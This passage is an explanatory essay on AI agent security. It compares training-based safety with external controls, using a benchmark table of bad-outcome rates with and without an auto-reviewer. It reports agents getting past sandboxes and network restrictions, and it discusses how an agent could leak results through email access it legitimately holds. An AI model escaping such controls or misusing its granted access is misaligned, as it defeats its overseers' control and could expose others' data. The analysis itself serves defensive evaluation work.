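From a security point of view, an agent shouldn't be able to do serious damage even if its training fails, so neither argument settles the matter. Engineers can test a network block directly and repair it in a day, and it works the same way whatever the agent has learned. The Indian Express reports that in September 2026 Nvidia released an open-source platform of controls meant to keep agents inside their sandboxes.

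OpenAI's results on a computer-use safety benchmark allow a rough comparison between changing the model and adding a control. They give the share of tests with a bad outcome:

| Model | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Adding the reviewer to Sol removed about 80% of the bad outcomes, nearly as much as replacing Sol with Astra. With Astra, the reviewer removed only 25% of the remaining bad outcomes. If it had removed 80% again, the rate would have fallen to about 0.5%, so most of Astra's remaining failures seem to be ones the reviewer also misses. A developer therefore can't use a control's catch rate on an old model to predict the violation rate with a new one, and needs to test the new model and the control together.

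External controls have failed too. Agents got past OpenAI's sandboxes in July, its network restrictions in September, and its hardened systems during red-teaming. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

Controls also do little to stop an agent from misusing access that its job requires. In the posting task, a developer can give the agent credentials only for the internal channel, so that it would have to break into another system to publish the results. If the job also involves emailing partners at other companies, the developer has to allow email. A filter may stop some attachments, but whether the agent puts the results in a message will depend largely on its training.
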